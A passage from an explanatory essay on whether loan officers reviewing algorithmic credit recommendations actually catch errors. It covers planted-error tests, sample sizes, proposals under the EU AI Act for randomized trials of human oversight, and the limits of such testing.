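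Such a test needs a fair number of files. If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated success rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but reviewing those 100 files takes 33 hours, plus the time for files without planted errors.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, went further. It argued that the assessment high-risk systems must pass should include randomized controlled trials of human oversight, and that nobody should use a system in its current form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. The writer cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. In a lending trial, researchers could give some officers sound recommendations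 on a set of old files and others recommendations tilted against one group, then compare the gaps in approvals. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

One objection is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Gaube and colleagues write that legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measures, and that standard evaluation methods may not suit a task that depends so much on the organization around it. An officer who catches 60% of planted errors may be much better than no review, or may give false comfort to a manager who assumes she catches them all.

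A test with planted errors also covers only the faults that someone thought to plant. If planted errors are more common than real ones, officers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors. In a trial before sale, the company that built the model would probably test people who don't have 25 files to finish that day, so the lender would need to repeat the trial with its own staff, and again whenever it changed their workload.

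A lender that doesn't test its officers' review is assuming that it works. A software fault tested the Allegheny County screeners by accident, but a lender can't count on that happening. If officers miss most of the planted errors, the lender can give them more time or hide the score until they have decided, then test them again. If they still miss most of the errors, the lender should stop counting their review as a safeguard and fix errors in the data and the model.
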